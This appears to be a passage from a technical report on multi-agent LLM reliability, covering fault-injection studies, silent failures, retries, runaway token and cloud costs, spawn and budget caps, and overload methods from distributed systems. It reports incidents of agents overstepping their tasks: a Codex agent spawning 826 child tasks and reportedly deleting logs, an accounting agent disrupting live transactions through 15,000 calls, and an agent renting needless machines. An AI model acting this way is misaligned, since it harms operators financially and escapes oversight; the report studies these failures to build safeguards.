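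The orchestration category has ten types. The most common are faulty coordination or handoff between agents (62 issues) and steps that run in the wrong order (40), together about half of the category. The others are endless loops, failure to stop, stopping too early, resource limits, choosing the wrong agent, poor agent design, lost context and conflicts between parallel agents. In one issue, a swarm kept timing out because it competed for resources with other active sessions. Rehman and colleagues list context overflow under memory and give the example of a single agent that had to store information from many others.

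The 22.0% is a share of reported issues, including some feature requests, so it doesn't measure how often orchestrators fail. Developers also report only the problems they notice. They can easily notice an agent that never starts, but they may never report a wrong balance that looks plausible.

### A wrong number in a chain

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) inserted faults one at a time into a chain of calculations in which each stage used the previous stage's result, because observed failures don't show what would have happened without a particular fault. A second version framed the same calculations as a loan application that passed through four business roles. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 30 runs per fault in each.

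| Fault | Correct final result, arithmetic | Correct final result, loan application | Later stages corrupted, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tool | 100% | 70% | 0 |
| Ambiguous delegation | 30% | 40% | 1.4 |
| False information in the context | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Conflicting outputs from subagents | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Acting too early | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |

When the tool failed, the model did the arithmetic by hand. When an instruction was ambiguous, it guessed the intended operation about a third of the time. It never recovered from the other three faults. Some runs retried automatically, but the retries repeated the step with the fault still present, so they produced the same error and only delayed its detection.

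A fault that spreads to later steps or other agents causes a cascade. Chen and colleagues measured a cascade's length by counting the later stages that went wrong. When they lengthened the chain from three to seven stages, the mean cascade across all faults except the failed tool grew from 0.9 to 4.7 stages. This count measures spreading more directly than the amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 in Kim and colleagues' scaling study, which came from token use.

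Most of that growth follows from the design of the experiment, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The three faults that the model never recovered from always corrupted every later stage, which is d − 2 stages in a chain of depth d. If a is the average cascade for ambiguous delegation, the overall mean is

(3(d − 2) + a) / 4

At a depth of seven, a was 3.7, which gives (15 + 3.7) / 4, or about 4.7. Only a depended on the model's behavior. It was 0.7, 1.4, 2.2, 2.5 and 3.7 at the five depths, always close to 70% of the maximum. This suggests that the model guessed the instruction correctly at the start about 30% of the time and otherwise never corrected the mistake in later stages.

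The experiment is also limited because one model played every stage, so there was no real team of agents, and Chen and colleagues wrote the faults into its prompts. A stage that receives a wrong number and nothing to compare it with is unlikely to notice the error. A subagent in the migration could query the old billing system, so "never" is too strong a prediction for it, but a plausible balance gives it no reason to make that query.

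### Reports that arrive incomplete

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into the messages between separate agents. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models and worked on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. 15,882 faults reached their targets, and 80.2% of the affected runs failed.

The researchers called a failure silent if the run continued after the fault, with no immediate rejection or stop, but ended unsuccessfully. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. That average depends on the mix of faults they chose, so the differences between faults are more informative.

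| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request to a worker lost | 2.3% |
| Worker's evidence lost | 0% |
| Worker's evidence too late | 0% |

The surrounding software can detect a lost message because the receiver is left waiting, but a shortened message can still look normal. In one run, the worker's report reached the verifier without three required fields, and the verifier accepted it. The final answer was correct, but Zhou and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the evidence behind the answer was incomplete. Their failure rates therefore include some correct answers that lacked proper support. In the migration, an equivalent failure would be an account with the correct balance but no record of where it came from.

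The study also suggests that a second route for evidence helps a system recover from some faults. A supervisor with one worker completed only 3.2% of the faulted tasks, and a simple chain of agents completed 3.3%. A design that the paper calls "flat" completed 53.0%. This design is the same chain with a second route that carries the worker's evidence straight to the final decision. Nearly all of its advantage came from faults that struck after the worker had produced the evidence, when the second route still had a good copy. When the fault struck earlier, the designs differed by less than one percentage point. A hierarchy could also have a second route, so the result doesn't show that hierarchies in general cope badly with faults.

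With the second route in place, most visible failures disappeared but most silent ones remained. Silent failures made up 51.6% of the failures that were left, compared with 18.1% for the supervisor and worker.

Losing information did less damage when agents had another chance to obtain it. In the website administration tasks, agents looked up tables repeatedly. The researchers examined 110 runs in which one of these results went missing and there was no second route. A later table arrived in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

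### Tools that stay broken

OrchestraBench's perfect score for failed tools is unusually good. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) found that tool faults reduced the quality of agents' work by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 on a ten-point scale. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for agents to call outside tools. The researchers based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source tool projects. About 71% of the injected faults were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed content, and 10% were delays or missing responses.

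The persistence of the faults helps explain the contrast. In Iannillo and colleagues' mix, 91.3% of the faults were permanent, meaning they recurred on every call until someone fixed the cause. A clear error message doesn't help much if every retry fails too. Bug reports probably overstate this share, because developers are more likely to report problems they can reproduce. The researchers also describe their mix as a stress test.

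The other difference is whether the agent can manage without the tool. Scores fell by only 19% on unit conversions, which a model can do from memory, but by 97% on tasks that needed live data about games. Managing without a tool can also hide a fault. One agent did all its conversions from memory, with no tool output to support them, and still scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. If the calculator fails, a migration subagent can add up invoices itself, but if it can't reach the old billing system, any balance it still reports is made up and hides the fault.

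Agents did better against temporary faults. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injected timeouts, rate limits (temporary refusals after too many requests), partial responses and changed data formats into the tools of single agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Agents that simply alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%), while those that also reflected on their failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta suggests that reflection may amplify faults, but the models are old, and with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

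### Do stronger models recover better?

Iannillo and colleagues compared OpenAI's open-weight models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Under faults, the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, and it finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% compared with 95.6%). The results are uncertain enough that either model could have a modest advantage. Both models were also limited to a context window of 16,000 tokens, and the larger one wrote longer outputs and encountered more faults per run. The agent framework may have mattered more than model size, since quality fell less with LangChain than with the other two frameworks, but the researchers call that evidence suggestive.

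Other studies found similar results. Zhou and colleagues recovered 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures by replacing only the model, and 19.3% to 27.0% by adding the second route. In *OrchestraBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from conflicting outputs in 10% of runs, while Sonnet 4.6 never did, but Opus handled ambiguous delegation less often than Sonnet (10% compared with 33%).

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at 15 models released over 24 months. They define fault robustness as accuracy under faults divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1:

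R = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

By the same calculation, the agents in the tool-fault study kept 3.23 / 8.08, or 0.40, of their score. Rabanser and colleagues combined this measure with others, such as consistency across repeated runs, and found that overall reliability had improved only a little while accuracy rose quickly. These models all predate the best ones now available, so the trend may have changed. Even so, stronger models will probably have limited effect on some faults. A better orchestrator can detect that a field is missing from a report, but it can't fill in the number without another source.

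### Why retrying repairs only some faults

The five fault-injection studies used different faults and measures of success, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Sorting the faults by whether they produce a visible error makes the results easier to reconcile.

| Study | Faults that announce themselves | Faults that look like normal output | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Failed tool | False context, conflicting outputs, acting too early | Full recovery from the first group in arithmetic, almost none from the second |
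| Zhou and colleagues | Lost or late messages | Missing or altered content | 0–2.3% of failures silent in the first group, 26.3–76.2% in the second |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Explicit errors, delays, missing responses | Wrong or malformed content | Quality down by 60%, with mostly permanent faults |
| Gupta | Timeouts, rate limits | Partial responses, changed formats | Recovery from 67.3–80.9% of the faults encountered |
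| Suresh Babu and Agrawal | Timeouts, malformed requests | Outdated or contradictory information, plausible wrong answers | 98.8% success with matched repairs, 94.5% with retries alone |

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) presents an orchestrator that identifies the likely cause of a failure and chooses a repair to match. It retries after a timeout, corrects a malformed request, refetches outdated information and cross-checks sources that contradict each other. Matching the repair to the cause helped most when the orchestrator had only one attempt at recovery. It completed 94.0% of tasks this way, compared with 88.2% when it replanned everything and 85.3% when it only retried.

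A retry happens only if something triggers it. If a billing system times out, the subagent receives an error and can try again. But if a subagent's report omits a customer's $80 credit, the orchestrator receives no error and moves on to the next account.

Suppose that the orchestrator retries anyway. A retry repeats the same request, so it helps only if something relevant has changed in the meantime. If the billing system times out on 20% of requests at random, the chance that three attempts in a row fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If 20% of the reports lack a credit because the instructions don't mention credits, the same instructions will produce the same gap on the third attempt. A permanent tool failure behaves like this too, even though it is visible. (A retry can also repeat an action that had already succeeded, such as crediting an account twice.)

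Finally, the orchestrator has to recognise that the new result is better. After a timeout this is easy, because a normal response replaces an error. But if one report gives a balance of $80 and the next gives −$80, the orchestrator needs other information to choose between them. Running a task twice exposes random errors, because the answers differ, but not errors that both runs share.

Chen and colleagues tested how much that other information matters. They gave the model the correct value from before the fault and allowed it to correct any anomaly, and it recovered from 67% of the hidden faults. Without the correct value, it recovered from 8%. Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit in a chain with a corrupted report. Checking the evidence and fetching it again repaired all 18 runs, but it repaired none when the same corruption also affected the new delivery.

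The two remedies can therefore complement each other. In a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, resending lost messages and suppressing duplicates repaired 67.9% of 106 failures. Checking the evidence and fetching it again repaired the other 32.1%, and no failure responded to both. For the migration, this means retrying timeouts automatically and checking every reported balance against the old system, even if the report looks complete.

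Suresh Babu and Agrawal reduced silent failures to 0.0% by adding such a check. Their tools were deterministic, and they chose both the faults and the repairs, which made checking easier than it would be with free text and unfamiliar errors. The frequency of incorrect verification in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* suggests a checking agent would miss some errors in practice.

### Faults without load

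None of these five studies increased the orchestrator's workload. Some injected symptoms of overload, such as timeouts and rate limits, but the orchestrator still had its usual number of tasks and reports. The same is true of *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which provides 275 traces, many with injected faults, for testing software that detects and locates faults. These experiments show what a fault does once it has occurred, but not how many more faults an overloaded orchestrator would cause or miss.

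A few other studies raised the load but did not inject faults. *DynAMO* (2026) ran up to 20 industrial diagnostic workflows at once. An average of 0.6 workflows failed when ten ran together, and 19.6 failed when 20 did. The workflows had overwhelmed the shared model service and databases, but their plans remained correct. Average running time dropped from 161 to 20 seconds, presumably because failed workflows ended early, so response times alone would have shown an improvement.

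*CORPGEN* (2026) comes closer to testing an overloaded agent. It gave a hierarchical agent running on an OpenAI computer-use model from March 2025 more and more office tasks in one continuous session.

| Tasks in the session | Share completed | Approximate number completed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25.0% | 3 |
| 23 | 17.4% | 4 |
| 35 | 12.9% | 4.5 |
| 46 | 14.1% | 6.5 |

The share of tasks finished fell by almost half, but the number finished rose, so by that measure the agent was getting less reliable without collapsing. The study doesn't report whether the unfinished tasks ended in visible errors or in plausible wrong results, which would matter more to a company with 400 customer accounts.

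Poor use of subagents can also overload a system. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) recorded recurring patterns in parallel programming work. In 20.6% of these patterns, and in 39.8% of those from Claude Code, the main agent had started too many subagents or given them too much to do, leaving too little time or too few resources for critical work. In a Kimi Code run, 17 subagents investigated how a program behaved, but none began to rebuild it. The main agent waited for all 17 reports and was still planning when the run ended, so the result passed none of its 785 tests.

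A simulation in *OrchBench* suggests how overload might produce hidden faults. It measured whether an orchestrator's plan passed information between tasks that depended on one another. Claude Opus 4.8's plans included 98.1% of these transfers with 500 tasks but only 44.1% with 1,000. If this happens in real systems, an orchestrator with too large a job will send out assignments with information missing. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, missing content was the fault that most often went unnoticed.

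## How do agent systems run out of tokens, money and shared limits?

A team of agents usually shares one budget and one account with the model provider, and often one machine. A single subagent can therefore use up what the others need, or what the orchestrator needs to finish the job. Shortages come much sooner if subagents can start their own subagents.

### One pool for the whole team

Suppose one of the 400 accounts in the billing migration has a damaged record, and its subagent keeps trying to repair it. Each attempt sends the subagent's whole context, now 100,000 tokens, to the model again. A hundred attempts use 10 million tokens, half the budget for the entire migration. At 50,000 tokens per account, the other half covers only 200 accounts and leaves nothing for comparing the final totals.

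An agent can use as many tokens waiting as working. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examines a mode of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, that keeps the model going until it reaches a goal. This mode restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, even when it is only waiting for something else to finish, and the model rereads a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens at every check. In an archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used this mode consumed half of all input tokens, about 72 times as many per session as the others, though some of the difference is probably due to longer tasks.

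The provider's rate limits usually apply to the whole team as well. Suppose the migration's limit is 2 million input tokens a minute, and each of the 12 subagents sends four 40,000-token requests a minute. Together they use 1.92 million tokens, leaving 80,000. That is enough for another subagent request, but not for the orchestrator's next request, which has a context of 150,000 tokens. Limiting each subagent to three requests a minute would leave room for three from the orchestrator.

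Subscriptions often also limit usage over several hours. According to *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* (2026), a blog post about Codex, one plan's five-hour allowance covers 75 to 400 standard tasks but only 5 to 10 in Ultra mode, which runs subagents in parallel. In late June 2026, some Codex users' allowances ran down while they were idle, and for some a single message used up the whole allowance. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), a Chinese report on the episode, lists the causes that OpenAI found, including automatic code reviews that ran too often, faulty task division that created extra subtasks, and repeated background retries. OpenAI reset all users' allowances twice within 48 hours.

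The same number of tokens can also cost different amounts of money. *The 272K Tripwire* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5 per million input tokens, but that the price of a whole request doubles once its input exceeds 272,000 tokens. A request of 270,000 tokens costs $1.35, and one of 280,000 costs $2.80. Each subagent can cross this boundary separately. OpenAI later set Codex's default window to an effective 258,400 tokens, which keeps ordinary sessions below it. A second post, *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* (2026), reports that in July 2026 the tool that started Codex subagents had no field for choosing a model, so in Ultra mode even simple subtasks ran on the parent's expensive model.

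Machines can also run short of resources, as Martin's team found when about 100 agents shared one. Suppose the migration runs on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, and the orchestrator and its 12 subagents use two gigabytes each. If one subagent then loads a 10-gigabyte export from the old billing system, the total rises from 26 to 36 gigabytes. The operating system may end a process to free memory, possibly the orchestrator. A subagent that fills the disk with logs can prevent the orchestrator from saving its plan. When there is a deadline, the agents also share time, and one slow subagent can use up the time the orchestrator needs for the final checks.

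### How one request becomes 781 agents

If every agent starts b others, and this continues through d levels below the first agent, the total number of agents is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1)

With five new agents each and four levels, this is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781.

| Levels below the first agent | Total if each starts three | Total if each starts five | Total if each starts ten |
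|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 13 | 31 | 111 |
| 3 | 40 | 156 | 1,111 |
| 4 | 121 | 781 | 11,111 |

Each agent in this tree starts only five others, so none does anything extreme. The first agent receives just five reports and may have no sign that hundreds of agents are running. If each agent uses 50,000 tokens, the request uses 39 million, nearly twice the migration's budget, and retries would add more. Removing the lowest level, which contains 625 of the 781 agents, would cut token use by 80%.

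### Three runaway bills

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports a July 10, 2026 incident in which a user asked a Codex agent to check a product's interface and the agent started 826 child tasks. The work spread to backend infrastructure, audits and release preparation, at an estimated cost of $78,000. The user had no spending cap or alert. The agent and its child tasks formed a hierarchy, but Cross doesn't say how many levels it had.

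Cross's article is a secondary account, and the $78,000 is an estimate, not an invoice. Token counts can also mislead about cost, because the provider charges less for cached text, which it has already processed. Local counters showed about 147.9 billion tokens for one group of 104 child tasks. At $5 per million, that much input would cost about $740,000, more than nine times the estimate for all 826 tasks, so most of it was probably cached. *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, involved a similar correction. Its 9.31 billion tokens were first described as billed, but 97.9% of them were cached text that the software had sent again.

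An accounting agent at an unnamed financial services company spent about $50,000 in under an hour, apparently without any subagents. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security firm Mandiant, describes the case, and Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The agent was reconciling anomalies in the company's ledger when it came across a corrupted null, a marker for a missing value, and the tool that should have formatted the record failed. Although nobody had attacked it, the agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls. It could also write directly to billing databases, and its loop disrupted live transactions.

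The average call cost about $3.33. At 250 calls a minute or more, the agent was spending over $800 a minute.

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account of a smaller case from May 2026. An agent asked to join DN42, a hobby network where people practise running the technology behind the internet. Its operator wanted an index of the network. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill of $6,531.30 from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers. According to the agent, its instructions forbade it to write code in repositories, so the operator had thought about some limits.

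*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that an agent with no spending limits rented five large machines for a job that a $10-a-month server could have done. When a deployment failed, the agent ran the same template again and created duplicates. Cross mistakes Lan Tian for the operator, so these details need some caution, but the size of the bill makes the duplicates plausible. Five machines would have to cost about $54 an hour each to reach $6,531 in a day, far more than AWS normally charges for that size. Data traffic may also have added to the bill, which AWS later reduced to $1,894.

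This agent created a subagent to take part in the network's chat channel, according to the Korean summary *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42*. But the bill was for rented machines and would have been about the same without the subagent.

### Limits on the number of agents

A cap on depth limits how many levels of agents there can be. With a cap of one level and five helpers per agent, one request produces six agents instead of 781. But a depth cap doesn't limit how many helpers each agent starts, so one agent could still start 826 directly.

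A cap on total spawns covers both. If the cap is 50, the 51st attempt fails wherever in the tree it comes from. Ordinary code must keep a single count for the whole tree, because a separate cap of 50 for each agent would allow 2,500 agents at the second level alone.

A cap on concurrent agents protects memory and rate limits but not the budget. If 16 agents can run at once and each needs ten minutes, all 781 still run, in 49 batches over about eight hours, and the bill is the same. The slower pace gives a person more time to notice. The cap can also freeze the system if it counts agents that are waiting for their helpers. With a cap of six, the first agent and its five helpers fill every slot. If each helper then waits for helpers of its own, the new helpers can never start.

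Developers set very different caps, from eight tasks in the Pi extension to 300 subagents at Moonshot. Software updates can also change a default, as happened with Codex's context window, so setting these caps explicitly is safer than relying on a tool's defaults.

### A budget that shrinks at every level

A budget can limit the cost of an agent tree of any shape if children draw on their parent's share, because each agent can then pass on only what it has left. Suppose the first agent has 20 million tokens, and every agent keeps 20% of its share and divides the rest equally among five children. Each child then receives 16% of its parent's share.

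| Level | Agents | Tokens each agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | 20,000,000 |
| 1 | 5 | 3,200,000 |
| 2 | 25 | 512,000 |
| 3 | 125 | 81,920 |
| 4 | 625 | 13,107 |

The total cannot exceed 20 million. An agent on the fourth level has too few tokens to move even one average account, so there is little point in spawning that far.

In the migration, the orchestrator could keep 2 million tokens for its own work and give each of the 12 subagents 1.5 million. The subagent with the damaged record would then run out after at most 15 attempts, and the other 11 subagents would lose nothing. With fixed shares, though, a subagent with easy accounts may finish with 500,000 tokens left while another runs out. Subagents should therefore return what they don't use so that the orchestrator can reassign it.

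The software also has to reserve the cost of a call before it begins. Suppose $5 remains in a shared pool and all 12 subagents check the balance at once. Each finds enough for a $5 call and makes one, so together they spend $60. If the software sets the $5 aside for the first subagent that requests it, it can refuse the other 11.

### Ceilings and alerts

Churchill argues that agents need a ceiling, checked before every paid action, that halts the agent and notifies a person. A ceiling prevents the next payment, whereas an alert only reports money already spent. At the accounting agent's average price per call, a limit of 200 calls would have held the bill to about $670. With only an alert, the agent would have spent more than $8,000 even if somebody had responded within ten minutes.

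The delay is longer for rented machines. In *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, Wiggers reports practitioners' warnings that cloud billing runs about a day behind what agents spend. The DN42 agent ran for only 24 hours, so a spending limit based on the bill might have taken effect after the money was gone. A check against the limit would have had to use each machine's estimated price before the agent rented it. Charges also continue after the agent is halted, until somebody shuts the machines down.

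| Limit | Codex agent with 826 child tasks | Accounting agent | DN42 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on depth | Helps only if child tasks started others | No effect | Almost no effect |
| Cap on concurrent agents | Slows the spending | No effect | No effect |
| Cap on total spawns | Stops the spawning at the cap | No effect | Almost no effect |
| Spending ceiling that halts | Stops the spending | Stops the spending | Stops it if the ceiling covers rented machines |

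Only the spending ceiling would have helped in all three cases, but it doesn't prevent every kind of harm. The accounting agent, for example, could have disrupted transactions with its first few calls. Churchill suggests letting such an agent propose corrections and having a person or a second check apply them.

Many companies have no such ceiling. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises, of which 21% relied entirely on monitoring after the fact, such as logs, and could not stop a runaway agent in real time. Another 30% used caps or throttling built into their platforms, and 25% had built gateways to intercept runaway agents. Relying on monitoring alone was only slightly less common among companies with at least 10,000 employees (18%) than among smaller ones (23%).

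The 21% comes from 107 companies, so its margin of error would be about eight percentage points even if the sample were random, and Plumb doesn't describe it as random. The true share could also be higher, because about a quarter of the companies controlled costs by sending heavy work to cheaper models, which makes a loop less expensive but doesn't end it. The four answers add up to roughly 100%. If each company gave only one answer, nearly half may have had no way to halt an agent.

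### Do hard limits stop useful work?

An agent system can run up a large bill without a fault. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes the spending of Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw. At $1.3 million a month, a $50,000 spending cap would stop the work after little more than a day.

Normal spending also changes quickly. In the article on the Codex case, Cross reports that the median OpenAI researcher's token spending rose from roughly $162 a day in July 2026 to over $600 by mid-August. A daily limit of three times the July median would have stopped the median researcher by mid-August. Providers can also change how they count usage. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had been undercounting the usage of some requests (Gupta, 2026, *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*).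 Codex users now reach their limits sooner at the same price, so a job that used to fit within an allowance may stop partway through.

Stopping a task partway can do more harm than letting it overspend. If the migration reaches its budget limit after a subagent has copied an account to the new system but before it has closed the old one, both systems may bill the customer.

The usual reply is to add a soft limit below the hard one. When spending reaches the soft limit, the orchestrator starts no new work and begins an orderly finish. The gap between the two limits has to cover everything that still needs doing:

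soft limit = hard limit − (number of subagents × most that one unfinished account can need) − cost of the final checks

Suppose finishing an open account can take up to 80,000 tokens and the final checks take 1 million. With 12 subagents and a hard limit of 20 million, the soft limit is 20 − (12 × 0.08) − 1, or about 18 million tokens. The last 2 million are for finishing the open accounts and comparing the totals.

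A soft limit works only if the orchestrator has time to respond and still follows instructions. The accounting agent would have gone from a soft limit of $800 to a hard limit of $1,000 in less than 15 seconds. Such cases need a hard limit, but it can apply to parts of a job as well as the whole. The migration could also have a hard limit of 200,000 tokens per account, four times the planned average. The subagent with the damaged record would then have to give up after two attempts at 100,000 tokens each. That would use 1% of the token budget and leave one account for a person to examine while work on the other 399 continued.

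## What can be borrowed from the way distributed systems handle overload?

A distributed system is a group of computers that work together over a network, where usually some computers (clients) send requests to others (servers). Engineers have dealt with overload in these systems for decades, and most of their methods have a counterpart in a team of agents. Two standard accounts are *Handling Overload* and *Addressing Cascading Failures*, chapters of Google's book on running reliable services. Amazon publishes similar advice in the Amazon Builders' Library, a collection of articles by its engineers.

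In *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, one of these articles, Yanacek defines a server's goodput as the requests it answers without errors and soon enough for the answers to be useful. In the billing migration, goodput is the number of accounts the orchestrator confirms each hour with the right balance.

### Spare units

The simplest protection is to have more capacity than the work needs. Engineers call a system N + 1 if it has one more unit than it needs, and N + 2 if it has two more. In an example from Google, each cluster of servers breaks down at 5,000 requests per second and the peak load is 19,000. Four clusters can handle that load, so a service built to N + 2 has six.

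The Amazon Builders' Library article *Static stability using Availability Zones* adds that the spare capacity should already be running when a failure happens. Starting new servers in an emergency depends on other systems, which may be failing too. Amazon services that run in three separate zones therefore have 50% more capacity than they need, and each zone runs at about 66% of the load it has handled in tests.

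The same proportions would work for the migration. If three machines have room for six subagents each, the 12 subagents fill two-thirds of the places, and when one machine fails, the other two can hold all 12. A thirteenth subagent would be a poor spare if the orchestrator is the bottleneck, because it would only send more reports. A second orchestrator on standby could take over after a crash, provided it can read the record of finished accounts. It would do little to prevent bad judgement, since the same model reading the same reports would probably make similar mistakes.

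Amazon also separates the control plane, which makes changes to a system, from the data plane, which does the daily work. If the control plane fails and can't start new virtual machines, existing ones keep running because their physical hosts store the information they need. An orchestrator resembles a control plane. If every assignment includes the list of accounts, the rules and the necessary access, 12 subagents can keep working through a half-hour orchestrator outage. They should leave their reports in a queue and not send reminders, because reminders could keep the orchestrator overloaded after it returns (a metastable failure).

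### How much of the context window should stay free?

Suppose the migration's orchestrator has a context window of 200,000 tokens. At the end of the job, it needs 30,000 to compare the totals of the two systems and settle the differences. It needs another 5,000 for a handoff note in case a person has to take over. All 12 subagents are at work, and each may return a report of up to 4,000 tokens, or 48,000 in all. That leaves

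200,000 − 30,000 − 5,000 − (12 × 4,000) = 117,000 tokens

New assignments should therefore stop when the context reaches 117,000 tokens, even though more than 40% of the window is still empty, because the outstanding reports will arrive whether or not there is room for them. If the orchestrator kept assigning accounts until it reached 165,000 tokens, the 48,000 tokens of reports would not fit, even if it skipped the reconciliation and the note.

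The limit can rise as the team winds down. If k reports will be outstanding after the next assignment, the orchestrator can make that assignment as long as its context is below

165,000 − 4,000k

This gives 117,000 tokens for 12 reports, 141,000 for six and 161,000 for one. Ordinary code should do the counting and enforce the 4,000-token maximum, with longer details saved in a file. Once the reports are in, the code can move the finished ones to the shared record to free room for more assignments.

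Some agent software already has a simpler version of this reserve. In *Linglong Agent Service* (2026), a guard sets aside room for the model's output before every request. If the input is too long for the remaining space, the guard first compresses the context, then summarises it more heavily, then moves material into files. If the input still doesn't fit, the guard returns an error. This reserve protects a single request, whereas the migration's reserve also covers reports that subagents haven't written yet.

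A reserve ensures room for the last steps, but the orchestrator may already be making worse decisions at 117,000 tokens. The search agents that Xia and colleagues studied began giving up long before their context windows were full.

### Deciding what to accept

Admission control means deciding whether to accept work before starting it. For example, a server might refuse new requests while a fixed number are in progress. Google recommends short queues for steady traffic, because a long queue makes every request slow. If a server takes 0.1 seconds to process each request and its queue holds ten times as many requests as it can process at once, a new request waits 1 second and finishes after 1.1 seconds.

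The migration's software could release a new account only while fewer than six reports are waiting. At 20 seconds per report, the orchestrator would need about two minutes to clear the queue. Code outside the model should apply this rule. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), language models used their own reasoning to decide how to share a limited resource. Groups of larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and groups of smaller models 53.8%, both well above the study's baseline.

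Load shedding drops the least important work first when a system has to refuse something. Google gives every request one of four levels of importance. When a client has used up its quota, a server refuses requests at one level only if it is already refusing all requests at lower levels. The table applies these levels to the migration.

| Google's level | Google's use | Possible use in the migration |
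|---|---|---|
| Critical plus | Failure would seriously affect users | A stop order, or a warning that a customer may be billed twice |
| Critical | Failure would affect users, perhaps less severely | Reports on accounts that subagents have started to move |
| Sheddable plus | Work that can wait minutes or hours | Assignments of new accounts |
| Sheddable | Work that may often be unavailable | Routine progress notes |

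New accounts rank below started ones because an overloaded orchestrator that favoured new accounts would leave many customers half moved. Yanacek describes the same problem in a service with a "start" and an "end" request. If the service favours "start" when overloaded, clients begin more and more work that they can't complete.

Refusing work also has to take little computation. Google warns that a server can become overloaded while spending most of its processor time rejecting requests. This is a serious problem for an orchestrator, because a model has to read a progress note before it can ignore it. Software therefore has to filter out the notes the orchestrator doesn't need before they enter its context.

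A website can often discard old requests, since a user who has waited ten seconds has probably reloaded the page. The orchestrator can only postpone a report on a half-moved account, so its queue has to survive a crash. *Cap-and-Track* (2026), which limits how many requests reach a model server, similarly keeps refused work in durable storage until there is room.

### Letting the receiver set the pace

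Backpressure is a signal that makes senders slow down when the receiver is full. AWS's *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2020) summarises one version, in which a small service working with a large one should control the pace. An orchestrator with 12 subagents is like the small service. It should take reports from a queue when it is ready for them, and subagents should receive new accounts only as the orchestrator catches up.

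Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HiveMind*, apply a method from internet traffic to agents that share one connection to a model provider. Their software sits between the agents and the provider and adjusts how many requests can run at once. If c is the current limit, then by default

- c rises by 0.5 while the average response time is at or below a target
- c falls by half when responses become too slow or an error occurs

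A single error reduces a limit of ten to five, and returning to ten takes ten good updates. The quick cut relieves the provider, and the slow rise avoids overloading it again.

Backpressure can also guide where work goes. *Augmented Backpressure for Decentralized Management of Agentic Networks* (2026) presents a method that routes requests to model servers according to the pressure in their queues and the saved results they hold, and tests it on a system with four graphics processors. This helps when another server is free, but a hierarchy with one orchestrator has nowhere else to send the reports.

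### How one request becomes 64 calls

Retries can undo these measures by multiplying the load. Google describes a service with three layers, each of which makes up to four attempts. If the database below them refuses every call, a single user action can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to it. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives a similar example in which three attempts at each of five layers produce 243 calls.

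In the migration, the layers could be the software that calls the billing system, the subagent that uses this software, and the orchestrator. The software tries four times before reporting a failure. The subagent makes four tool calls for each assignment, and the orchestrator assigns the account four times. The billing system therefore receives 64 calls for one account, or 768 if this happens to all 12 subagents at once.

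The same rules are almost harmless when failures are rare. If each call fails independently with probability p, and a layer retries only after every attempt below it has failed, the average number of calls is

(1 − p⁶⁴) / (1 − p)

| Share of calls that fail | Average calls per request |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 47 |
| 100% | 64 |

Retries therefore add the most load when the system is least able to handle it. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) calculates a higher figure, 6.6 calls at a failure rate of 50%, from (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛)³. This formula assumes that half the attempts fail at every layer, even when the layer below has succeeded. In the paper's simulation of failures that occur together, 41.5% of requests succeeded with standard retries and 55.4% with no retries.

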